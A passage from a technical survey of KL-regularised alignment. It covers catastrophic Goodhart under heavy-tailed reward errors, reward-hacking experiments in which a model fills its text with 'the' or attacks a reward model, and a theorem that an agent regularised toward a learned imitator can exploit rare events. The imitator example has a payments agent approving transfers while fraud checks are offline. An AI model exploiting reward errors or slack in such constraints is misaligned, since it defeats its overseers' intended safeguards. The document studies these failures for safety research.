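*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces this upper bound with an exact result for the best policy under a penalty. The gain in reward equals β times the sum of the divergences in both directions, KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*). This follows from averaging r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z under each policy and subtracting. For a normal reward, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2b), so the earlier bound can't be improved in that case. The result doesn't apply to a heavy-tailed reward, because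 no best policy exists.

### From distributions to language models

The argument so far changes the distribution of rewards directly, but a language model can only choose tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models by using the facts that adding a token has no random consequences and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of every text scoring above t by one factor and that of every other text by another. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The model can produce the new distribution of texts by giving each next token the probability it has in that distribution, given the tokens so far.

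So if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀ and the true utility is light-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The proof applies the exponential-moment inequality to V to show that a policy this close to π₀ can't improve average utility by much, regardless of the reward model. It does not assume that error and utility are independent.

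"Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing. If V has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.02 nats can't lower average utility by more than 0.2. But if the lower tail of V is heavy, as it would be if the reference policy very occasionally did immense harm, a tiny divergence could reduce average utility without limit.

Such a policy would be hard to notice from the agent's outputs alone, since almost all of them look like the reference policy's. Developers who record rewards during training could notice it more easily, because a score above 10,000 stands out when the average is 1.5.

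### When independent errors do no harm

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, average utility under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This follows directly from the formula for that policy.

Independence means that the probability of a pair (x, v) under π₀ is the product of their separate probabilities. The best policy multiplies this product by exp((x+v)/β), which is exp(x/β)·exp(v/β), so the two quantities remain independent. The new distribution of V is the old one reweighted by exp(v/β), as if the agent had trained on true utility with the same β. The error does not change the utility achieved at a given β, but it adds to the KL divergence.

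As β approaches zero, the average utility of the best policy for an agent trained on true utility V passes every level that the reference policy π₀ ever exceeds. To see this, let p be the probability under π₀ that V exceeds some level m. The agent could produce only texts with V above m, at a divergence of ln(1/p), and would then score more than m − β·ln(1/p). The best policy scores at least as high, so its average utility is at least m − β·ln(1/p). For example, if one text in a thousand from π₀ is better than m and β is 0.1, average utility will be at least m − 0.7.

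An agent with a KL budget gains less utility than it would with a perfect reward, because it uses part of the budget raising the error. If X and V are normal with equal variances, it gains 71% as much.

The derivation needs E_ref[exp(X/β)] and E_ref[exp(V/β)] to be finite, and letting β approach zero requires this for every β. Light tails don't guarantee it. An exponential error with P(X > x) = exp(−x) is light-tailed, but E_ref[exp(X/β)] is infinite when β is 1 or less. When β is below 1, each additional unit of error raises the reward by 1 and the KL divergence by one nat, which increases the penalty by only β. The agent can therefore raise its penalised reward indefinitely while utility stays at its initial value.

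| Error under π₀ | Most a small KL budget can buy | When a KL penalty has a best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded or normal | A small rise in reward | For every β |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = exp(−x) | A small rise in reward | Only for β above 1 |
| Heavy-tailed | Any rise in reward | Never |

The paper's printed proof of this result, Theorem 4, is circular. It splits average utility at the median of the proxy reward and arrives at an inequality with the same average on both sides. It then assumes that the average on the right is infinite, which is the claim to be proved. The formal statement also omits the independence assumption, though the surrounding text includes it. With independence and finite exponential moments for every β, the direct argument above proves the conclusion.

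### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption because it requires that a text's quality give no information about how badly the reward model will misjudge it. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that preceded the paper, its writers explained that they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high measurement also selects for errors that raise it. They found it more interesting that bad outcomes were possible even when error and utility were independent.

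Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet optimisation still stalls. Utility V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre texts with large errors, because the error has a wider spread than utility.

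They state that average utility tends to 0 as selection for the proxy becomes more extreme. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because among the mediocre texts the better ones need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same limit. Its average utility is 0.49 at β = 0.5 and 0.89 at β = 0.1, whereas an independent error would have allowed averages of 2 and 10. The example still supports their point, because average utility stays below 1 when it could have grown without limit.

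If the reward model instead makes these errors only when V lies between −2 and −1, average utility tends to −1, which is worse than the reference policy's average of 0. The proxy is still unbiased and positively correlated with utility under π₀.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence more systematically, modelling optimisation as selecting cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold. It considers goals and errors that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting for an ever higher proxy still raises the average goal without limit. With a KL penalty instead of a threshold, the best policy for the same variables shifts average utility by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β. Utility falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance of V, in which case the proxy and utility are negatively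 correlated from the start. Designers could detect that by checking a sample of ordinary texts, but this check would miss the problem in the example with the mediocre texts, where the correlation is positive.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal is never negative and averages 1 before optimisation. When the parameters give the error an x⁻³ tail, the goal averages 0.001 among cases with errors above 10. A lighter tail here makes the average goal fall faster as the error threshold rises, so the tail alone doesn't determine how much damage a given amount of optimisation does.

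Dependence between error and utility is also Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation for the falling utility in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their theory predicts no such fall when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed. They suggest that texts with very high errors may have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they measured.

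### Selecting by a threshold

The effect of heavy tails doesn't depend on measuring distance by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as sampling from π₀ and keeping only texts whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. They assume that X and V are independent, that the upper tail of V is lighter than that of X by somewhat more than a factor of t, and that X meets a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. As t increases, the average utility of the surviving texts returns to its value under π₀. This happens because a very large sum of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed quantity is nearly always due to the heavy-tailed one, so a high proxy reward is almost no evidence of high utility. If instead the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the surviving texts grows without limit.

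*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result, using the correlation between goal and measure as the measure is optimised. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether further optimisation is useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

Kwa and colleagues checked the threshold results with best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They drew the error X and the utility V independently from known distributions, gave V twice the standard deviation of X whenever X had a finite standard deviation, and varied N from 1 to 65,536. When the error was normal, utility rose with N throughout. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed lognormal or Student t errors, utility rose at first and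 began to fall at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only around the largest N. When the error followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, utility never rose noticeably above zero.

These runs suggest that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some optimisation is still useful before the decline. A best-of-100 agent has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the reference policy, and in most of the combinations it was still improving or close to its peak.

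Commenters on the forum version of the work objected that true utility may be heavy-tailed too, since a few texts, decisions or inventions might be worth far more than the rest. Policies with a small KL divergence from π₀ could then achieve enormous utility, enormous error or both, and the theorems about KL divergence don't establish which of these policies training will find. For threshold selection with independent X and V, the quantity with the heavier tail usually accounts for the extreme scores, so a heavy-tailed error is harmless if utility has a much heavier tail. Without independence, the outcome depends on what the texts with the largest errors are like.

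### Whether training would find the bad policy

A language model with a limited context length can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward is effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their actual range. A lower maximum helps more. If the x⁻³ reward has a maximum of 100, raising the mean by 15 takes about 1.6 nats instead of 0.02. A maximum of a million would leave the first three rows of the earlier table almost unchanged.

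The theorems also show only that bad policies exist. An agent that learns from sampled texts has to sample a text with an extreme reward before it can learn to favour that text. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment used two million continuations. If an event has a probability of 10⁻¹² under π₀, the chance that it occurs at least once in that many samples from π₀ is about two in a million.

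Best-of-N has a similar limitation, because it can't make any text more than N times as likely as it was under π₀. For the x⁻³ reward, best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 5.9 nats and an average reward of 13.5. The policy from the table gets a higher average reward with a divergence of 0.02 nats, but drawing a thousand samples can't produce that policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that the reward gain of best-of-N grows at most like (ln N)^(1/θ) when the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This growth is slow unless θ is very small.

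Reinforcement learning can reach extreme rewards without first sampling one by chance if it can approach them in small steps. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with an artificial error in its reward. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Each additional "the" raised the reward slightly, so training could increase the count gradually. They adjusted the KL penalty automatically during training to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later, its completions consisted largely of that word, and its proxy reward exceeded a billion.

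Kwa and colleagues don't claim that every heavy-tailed reward leads to this failure, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case utility might grow as well.

The paper's argument about a fixed KL budget is more pessimistic. In it, an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are. Once the hacks earn enormous rewards, good ordinary answers add almost nothing to the average reward, so the agent gains by giving up quality and using its whole KL budget for hacking. The argument is informal, and only one training run in the paper bears on it.

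### Measured reward tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails: a model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the results were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues then had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, and these scores looked roughly normal. This second test matters more because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

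A sample of 16,000 reveals little about events rarer than about one in 16,000, and the theorem depends on the extreme tail. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best input it found scored only 2.24, and its log probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise copied the chat model would have a KL divergence of 0.01·(1,339.70 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats.

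The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.026. That figure follows from an average score of −0.33 for the chat model, but the printed subtraction uses +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019. Either gain is tiny. If the scores were normally distributed, the same 13.35 nats could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

The search could have missed hacks that require less KL divergence, because it was for high scores, with no preference for texts the chat model was likely to write, and it covered a minute part of the space of possible inputs. The measurements are also of the reward, while the positive result requires the error to be light-tailed. The reward could be light-tailed even if the error isn't, because heavy tails in error and utility could cancel in the sum, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

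Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured reward tails separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, which is a different sense from the one used here. Rewards in that range have finite exponential moments, so their heavy tails can't produce catastrophic Goodhart. The variation between prompts is still relevant, because a test that pools all prompts could miss a few with unusually extreme scores.

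Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers and stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, and scored its answers with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With the stretched rewards, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally continued to rise.

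They also trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, which uses a different vocabulary, and left out the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. An independent reward model's score for the same outputs rose and then fell.

The attack shows that a reward model whose scores are well behaved on ordinary text can give abnormally high scores to text that an optimiser has found. It is weaker evidence for catastrophic Goodhart, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, and Zhang and colleagues measured the tail while training the attacking policy. The attack also fed the reward model the wrong vocabulary, which few deployed systems would do.

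So there is currently little evidence that ordinary reward models have heavy-tailed errors on ordinary text. The risk is greater when the reward comes from events in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for profit, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, and researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a loss at the limit as for one a hundred times larger, so it would have no reason to prefer the smaller loss.

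## When the reference policy is a learned imitation

In practice, designers use a model that imitates a trusted policy as the reference policy, and the guarantees that hold for a trusted reference policy do not carry over to the imitation. Let τ be the trusted policy of the people being imitated, ξ the model trained to predict it, and π the agent's policy. A KL limit keeps KL(π‖ξ) small, but safety depends on KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the people.

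### What training makes small

Training presents the model with actions that demonstrators took and charges it −ln ξ(a), the log loss, for each action a. Its average loss is

E_τ[−ln ξ(a)] = H(τ) + KL(τ‖ξ),

where H(τ) is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which no model can reduce. Minimising the log loss therefore minimises KL(τ‖ξ). This divergence is an average over what the demonstrators do, so an action they never take affects it only by using up probability that the model could have given to other actions.

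Cohen and colleagues prove that for an agent's policy π, a trusted policy τ and a learned imitation ξ, KL(π‖ξ) and KL(τ‖ξ) can both be tiny while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which would limit how far apart two policies could be if both were close to a third. The proof uses a single decision between an ordinary action and a forbidden one. τ never takes the forbidden action, while ξ and π both take it with probability ε/2, for some ε between 0 and 1. Then KL(π‖ξ) is zero, KL(τ‖ξ) is −ln(1−ε/2), which is less than ε, and KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

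With ε = 0.02, the model ξ gives the forbidden action a probability of 1%, and KL(τ‖ξ) is 0.01 nats. An agent that copies ξ exactly would satisfy even a KL budget of zero, but over a hundred such decisions it would have a 63% chance of taking the forbidden action at least once.

An agent that maximises reward can do far more than copy. The table shows how the model's error affects its training loss and how much divergence from ξ the agent needs to take the forbidden action every time.

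| Probability of the forbidden action under ξ | Extra training loss per decision, in nats | KL(π‖ξ) if the agent always takes it, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 0.000000001 | 20.7 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, training cuts the extra loss by a factor of ten million but raises the agent's KL penalty only from 4.6 to 20.7 nats.

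The training loss is also an average over situations, so it barely constrains the model in situations that seldom occur in the data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) quantifies this for a predictor of binary sequences. If an opening sequence has probability q in the training distribution, replacing the model's next N predictions along one continuation with coin flips adds at most q bits per prediction to the average loss, or qN bits in total. When q is one in a million, the model can make a thousand useless predictions in a row while its average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. In an environment that always produces that opening and continuation, the model would make all thousand.

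Li and Teng also prove that, averaged over environments in their training proportions, the extra squared prediction error is at most proportional to the extra loss. This is reassuring when users' requests resemble the training data, but less so when an agent can steer itself into rare situations because they offer more reward.

### The Bayesian imitator

Cohen and colleagues ask whether an ideal learner would solve the problem. Their Bayesian imitator starts with a model class, a countable set of candidate models of the demonstrators. Each candidate ν gives probabilities for the next action after any history h. The prior w(ν) is the weight that the imitator gives to ν before seeing any data, and the weights add up to 1. The posterior is the weight after the history h:

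w(ν|h) ∝ w(ν)·ν(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to the history as a whole. The imitator predicts with the mixture, the average of the candidates' predictions under their posterior weights:

ξ(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h)·ν(a|h), summed over every ν in the class.

Li and Teng explain that a sufficiently flexible network that minimises log loss on data from many sources would make the same predictions as the mixture, with each source's prior weight equal to its share of the training data. The Bayesian imitator is therefore an idealisation of what language models are trained to do, although they do not perform its calculation explicitly.

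Suppose an imitator is trained on the records of a company's payments staff and has only two candidate models. The careful model predicts that employees refuse every transfer when the fraud-checking system is offline. The lax model predicts that they approve every such transfer, and is otherwise identical. The careful model has a prior weight of 99% and the lax model 1%. The system was never offline in the ten million training records, so both models gave the same probability to every recorded action, and their posterior weights are still 99% and 1%.

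The real employees would never approve a transfer without the fraud check, but when the system first goes offline, the imitator ξ gives approval a probability of 0.99·0 + 0.01·1, or 1%. An agent that approves the transfer with certainty has an infinite KL divergence from the employees, but its divergence from ξ is ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, about 4.6 nats. That is less than half of the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful story continuations.

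Only the first approval adds those 4.6 nats of divergence. After it, the history contains an action to which the careful model gave zero probability, so the lax model's posterior weight rises to 100%. The imitator then predicts approval with certainty for as long as the system is offline, and the agent can approve a thousand more transfers with no further divergence. This happens because the imitator treats the agent's actions as if the demonstrators had taken them, much as a language model continues whatever text it has already written.

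A single record of an employee refusing a transfer while the system was offline would have eliminated the lax model, but more records of ordinary days would not have helped. If the lax model instead gave each of these transfers only a 50% chance of approval, ten recorded refusals would raise the agent's initial KL penalty from 5.3 to 12.2 nats.

### Why good prediction leaves bad actions open

The imitator's data do not justify giving the lax model no weight, even though doing so would protect the company. If there is a 1% chance that an employee will approve the transfer, predicting 1% gives an expected log loss of 0.056 nats. Predicting one in a million gives 0.138 nats, and predicting zero gives an infinite expected loss. A predictor minimises its expected log loss by reporting its actual uncertainty, which in an unfamiliar situation usually means spreading probability over several possible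 actions.

The mixture also comes with a strong guarantee. Since ξ(h) is the sum of w(ν)·ν(h) over all candidates, it is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(h) ≥ w(ν)·ν(h).

Taking logarithms shows that the imitator's total log loss, on any sequence of any length, exceeds that of candidate ν by at most ln(1/w(ν)). *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents this as a form of optimality, because the mixture does almost as well as whichever candidate turns out to predict best. If the employees had been lax, the imitator's total log loss would have been at most 4.6 nats higher than that of a predictor that was certain of this from the start.

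The same inequality makes the imitator exploitable. KL(ν‖ξ) is both the imitator's expected extra loss when the demonstrators follow ν and the agent's divergence from the reference policy when the agent follows ν. So if the imitator would adapt to surprising behaviour by the demonstrators with little extra loss, the agent can behave the same way with little KL divergence. If the imitator is Bayesian, the agent can follow any candidate policy indefinitely with a total KL divergence of at most ln(1/w) nats, where w is the candidate's posterior weight when the agent starts.

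When an imitator assigns an action a probability of 1%, this can mean that demonstrators take the action once in a hundred times, or that there is a 1% chance, given what the imitator has learned, that they always take it. The KL formula does not distinguish these cases. In the second case, sampling actions from the imitator would cause harm in about 1% of the situations where this uncertainty arises. An agent maximising a flawed reward can instead choose whichever action has the highest reward among all those the data have not ruled out.

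### Solomonoff induction

The KL penalty for misbehaving depends on the prior weight of candidates like the lax model. Cohen and colleagues use a very broad model class, taken from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. The candidates are computer programs, and shorter programs have more weight.

Each program receives the history so far and an endless supply of random coin flips, and it may output a next symbol. The chance that it outputs a given symbol is the probability it assigns to that symbol. Some programs run forever on some inputs without producing anything. For example, a program might use two coin flips to output A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/2, and otherwise loop endlessly, so its probabilities add up to 3/4. A semi-distribution is an assignment of probabilities that add up to 1 or less, and the missing probability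 is the chance that no symbol appears. Solomonoff's class has to include programs that can run forever because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always finish.

The universal prior gives a program of length n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. For these weights to have a finite sum, the programming language must be prefix-free, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a small prefix-free language, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. In a full programming language, the mixture's probability for a history is the chance that a computer running random bits outputs a sequence beginning with that history.

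The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Similarly, the complexity K(E) of an event E, such as the fraud-checking system going offline, is the length of the shortest program that decides whether any given history belongs to E.

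These lengths convert to KL divergence at 0.693 nats per bit. If the shortest program for the lax model is 20 bits longer than the one for the careful model, the lax model gets about a millionth of the careful model's weight. As long as no data distinguish the two models, an agent can then switch from careful to lax behaviour with a KL divergence of roughly 14 nats. The universal-prior theorem uses this relationship to bound the KL divergence that an agent needs for near-optimal reward.

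Solomonoff induction's predictions converge on the true probabilities if a program can simulate the data source, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes as a very weak assumption. According to Li and Teng, the total squared prediction error is at most proportional to the complexity of the source, however long the sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 693. But the bound applies to an average over the histories that the source itself produces. For an imitator, these are histories in which the demonstrators act, so the guarantee no longer applies when an agent takes over and acts differently.

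The choice of programming language affects every program's length. Any universal language can run programs written in another by first including an interpreter, so switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. But the constant has no upper limit, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a poor choice can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. The choice also matters for the agent, since a simple kind of misbehaviour could require a long program in an awkward language.

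### What a computer can approximate

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. To estimate the probability that one program gives to a symbol, a computer can run the program on every string of i coin flips, stop each run after i steps, and take the fraction of runs that output the symbol. As i increases, the estimate never falls and approaches the true value. But nobody can tell in general how close it is, because a run that has produced nothing so far might still output the symbol later.

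| Quantity | Best available approximation |
|---|---|
| One program's probability for the next action | Estimates that only rise towards the true value |
| The mixture's probability for a whole history | Estimates that only rise towards the true value |
| The mixture's probability for the next action, given the history | Estimates that approach the true value but may rise and fall |
| Kolmogorov complexity, K(x) | Estimates that only fall towards the true value |

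A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, and limit computable if the estimates converge but can move in either direction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classifies the mixture's probability for a whole history as lower semicomputable and its next-symbol prediction as limit computable. The prediction is harder to compute because it is a ratio of two probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both rise. Cohen and colleagues show how to build a sequence of computable semi-distributions that converges to ξ, so KL regularisation towards ξ is still well defined in theory.

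Every computable predictor has this limitation. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that nobody can build an AI system that uses Solomonoff prediction, although defenders of the method treat it as a standard for real systems to approximate.

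### The claim that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior might make dangerous predictions even when no agent is optimising against it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the argument in detail. The prior weights programs by their length and ignores their running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have substantial weight. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. They could make their universe's output match those people's observations for years, then distort it at an important moment. Xu guesses that specifying a universe with such beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas the observations before an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. A program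 that reproduces the observations by simulating these beings might therefore be shorter than one that describes our world and locates the right sensor in it.

The main reply is that the beings could not control the output reliably, because they cannot tell from inside their universe which part of it the program reads out. Xu answers that they could send the same message through many likely channels, and that honest programs also need extra bits to locate the right data. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), adds that the universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and that its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

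Christiano's argument requires the manipulated programs to have a large share of the posterior weight, since otherwise they would hardly affect the predictions. A KL-regularised agent can exploit a candidate with far less weight. A candidate with a posterior weight of one in a million changes the probability of any action by at most one in a million, but an agent can follow it while diverging from the reference policy by at most about 13.8 nats. The candidate also doesn't have to contain any scheming beings, since a slightly mistaken model of the payments staff is enough. KL regularisation would therefore have this weakness even if Christiano's argument were wrong.

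## The universal-prior theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bayesian imitator with the universal prior restrains an agent only weakly when something happens for the first time. The agent can then switch from imitating the demonstrators to pursuing its reward almost perfectly, and the KL divergence of the switch has an upper bound that stays the same however long the new behaviour lasts. The bound depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the new event and the reward, and hardly at all on how much data the imitator has seen.

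### What the theorem states

At each turn, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the history h records both. The history begins with the demonstrators' actions, and the agent takes over later. The imitator ξ is again the reference policy.

The agent maximises U, a function that assigns a number to the complete history at some final step. Cohen and colleagues call U a utility function, but it serves as the proxy reward, because they are concerned with cases in which maximising it would be bad. V*(h) is the highest expected value of U that any policy can reach from h onwards. The expectation uses ξ's predictions of the observations, so V*(h) is optimal according to the agent's own forecasts.

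An event E is a set of histories. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter used this definition in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), where an event has happened once any stage of the history so far belongs to the set. E is unprecedented at h if h is the first stage that belongs to it. For example, an outage of the payments company's fraud-checking system is unprecedented the first time it happens.

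The theorem says that if E is unprecedented at h, then for every v below V*(h) there is a policy π whose expected U from h onwards is above v, and for which

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ·ln 2 nats, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)).

Each term of Δ is a length in bits.

| Term | What it measures | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| K(U) | The shortest program that computes U | Adding up the value of completed transfers |
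| K(E) | The shortest program that decides whether a history belongs to E | Looking for a message that the fraud-checking system is offline |
| K(v·ξ(h)) | The shortest program that prints the number v·ξ(h) | The score at which a search for a good policy can stop |
| d | Fixed instructions, the same for every U, E and v | The search procedure, and the code that joins the other parts |

The size of d depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues do not estimate it.

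The third row of the table solves a computability problem. The proof needs a program that searches for a nearly optimal policy and stops when a policy's estimated value passes a target. The target can't be v itself, because the expected value of U given h is a ratio with ξ(h) in the denominator, and estimates of a ratio can rise and fall. Multiplying by ξ(h) removes the denominator and leaves a quantity whose estimates only rise, so the program can search until its estimate passes v·ξ(h). The search might never end if v were at or above V*(h), so v has to be below it.

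The target usually takes few bits to specify. Eight significant binary digits are enough to come within 1% of any number, and the rest of the description gives the power of two by which to multiply them. For a history of a trillion bits, ξ(h) may be as small as two to the power of minus a trillion, so the exponent can be around a trillion. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a code that writes a whole number n in about log₂n + 2·log₂log₂n bits, up to a constant, so a trillion takes about 50 bits. The whole term is then roughly 60 bits, or 40 nats, for a policy within 1% of the best achievable value.

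The divergence in the theorem also differs a little from the one in earlier sections, which averaged over the environment's randomness. Cohen and colleagues define it as

KL(π‖ξ) = max over o of Σ π(a)·ln( π(a)/ξ(a) ), summed over every action sequence a,

where o is a sequence of observations from h to the final step, and both probabilities take those observations as given. A policy therefore can't stay within the limit merely because the environment rarely produces the observations after which it departs from ξ. Taking the maximum makes the theorem stronger, since it has to find a policy with a small divergence whatever the observations turn out to be.

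### The proof, step by step

For any program s that predicts the demonstrators' actions, we can build a second program from it, called its twin. The twin checks whether E has happened. Until then, it runs s and makes the same predictions. Once E has happened, it searches for a policy whose expected U is above v, and from then on it predicts that the demonstrators will follow it. In the payments example, the lax model of the staff was a simple twin of the careful one.

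The twin consists of s, the three short programs in the table, and the fixed instructions, so it is at most Δ bits longer than s. The universal prior halves a program's weight for every additional bit, so the twin's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.

The demonstrators' recorded actions cannot change this ratio, however many there are, because the twin and the original gave every action before E the same probability. The observations don't change it either, because Cohen and colleagues' imitator weights its action-predicting programs only by how well they predicted actions.

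Every program has a twin, and the posterior weights of all the programs add up to 1, so the twins together have a posterior weight of at least 2^(−Δ). The demonstrators' own complexity does not appear in this bound because the bound sums over all the twins. The twin of a single program, even the one that describes the demonstrators correctly, would contribute only 2^(−Δ) times that program's posterior weight, which could be very small if the data had not yet distinguished it from the others.

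Call the policy that the search finds π*. All the twins use the same search and the same target, so after E they all predict π*. The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is the weighted average of what all the programs predict, and the twins' share of that average is a lower bound on the whole:

ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ)·π*(a), for every action sequence a and every sequence of observations.

Dividing and taking logarithms gives ln(π*(a)/ξ(a)) ≤ Δ·ln 2. The KL divergence is an average of this log ratio, so it is also at most Δ·ln 2, and the theorem follows.

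The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem, because it keeps the log ratio below Δ·ln 2 on every trajectory, not only on average. Replacing the KL budget with a hard cap on each trajectory's log ratio would therefore not avoid the result. The inequality also covers environments whose observations depend on the agent's actions, which the definition of KL above excludes because it fixes the observations in advance.

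The last step takes the ln(1/w) bound on following a candidate policy and applies it to all the twins at once. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves that bound for the true source of a sequence, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* considers a predictor that has already seen the beginning of a sequence. Cohen and colleagues apply the same kind of bound to a policy that the demonstrators never followed.

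A similar construction can make an agent more cautious when applied to models of the environment instead of models of the demonstrators. Ebtekar and Cohen consider an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. Every environment model has a counterpart that agrees with it until E and gives a reward of −L at every step afterwards. These pessimistic models keep a posterior weight of 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor, however good the rewards have been. If L is large enough, a simple new event lowers the agent's expected reward so far that it hands control to a trusted mentor. In a KL-regularised agent, by contrast, the models that change at E only loosen the constraint on its actions, because the imitator's uncertainty does not affect the rewards the agent expects.

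### Bits and nats

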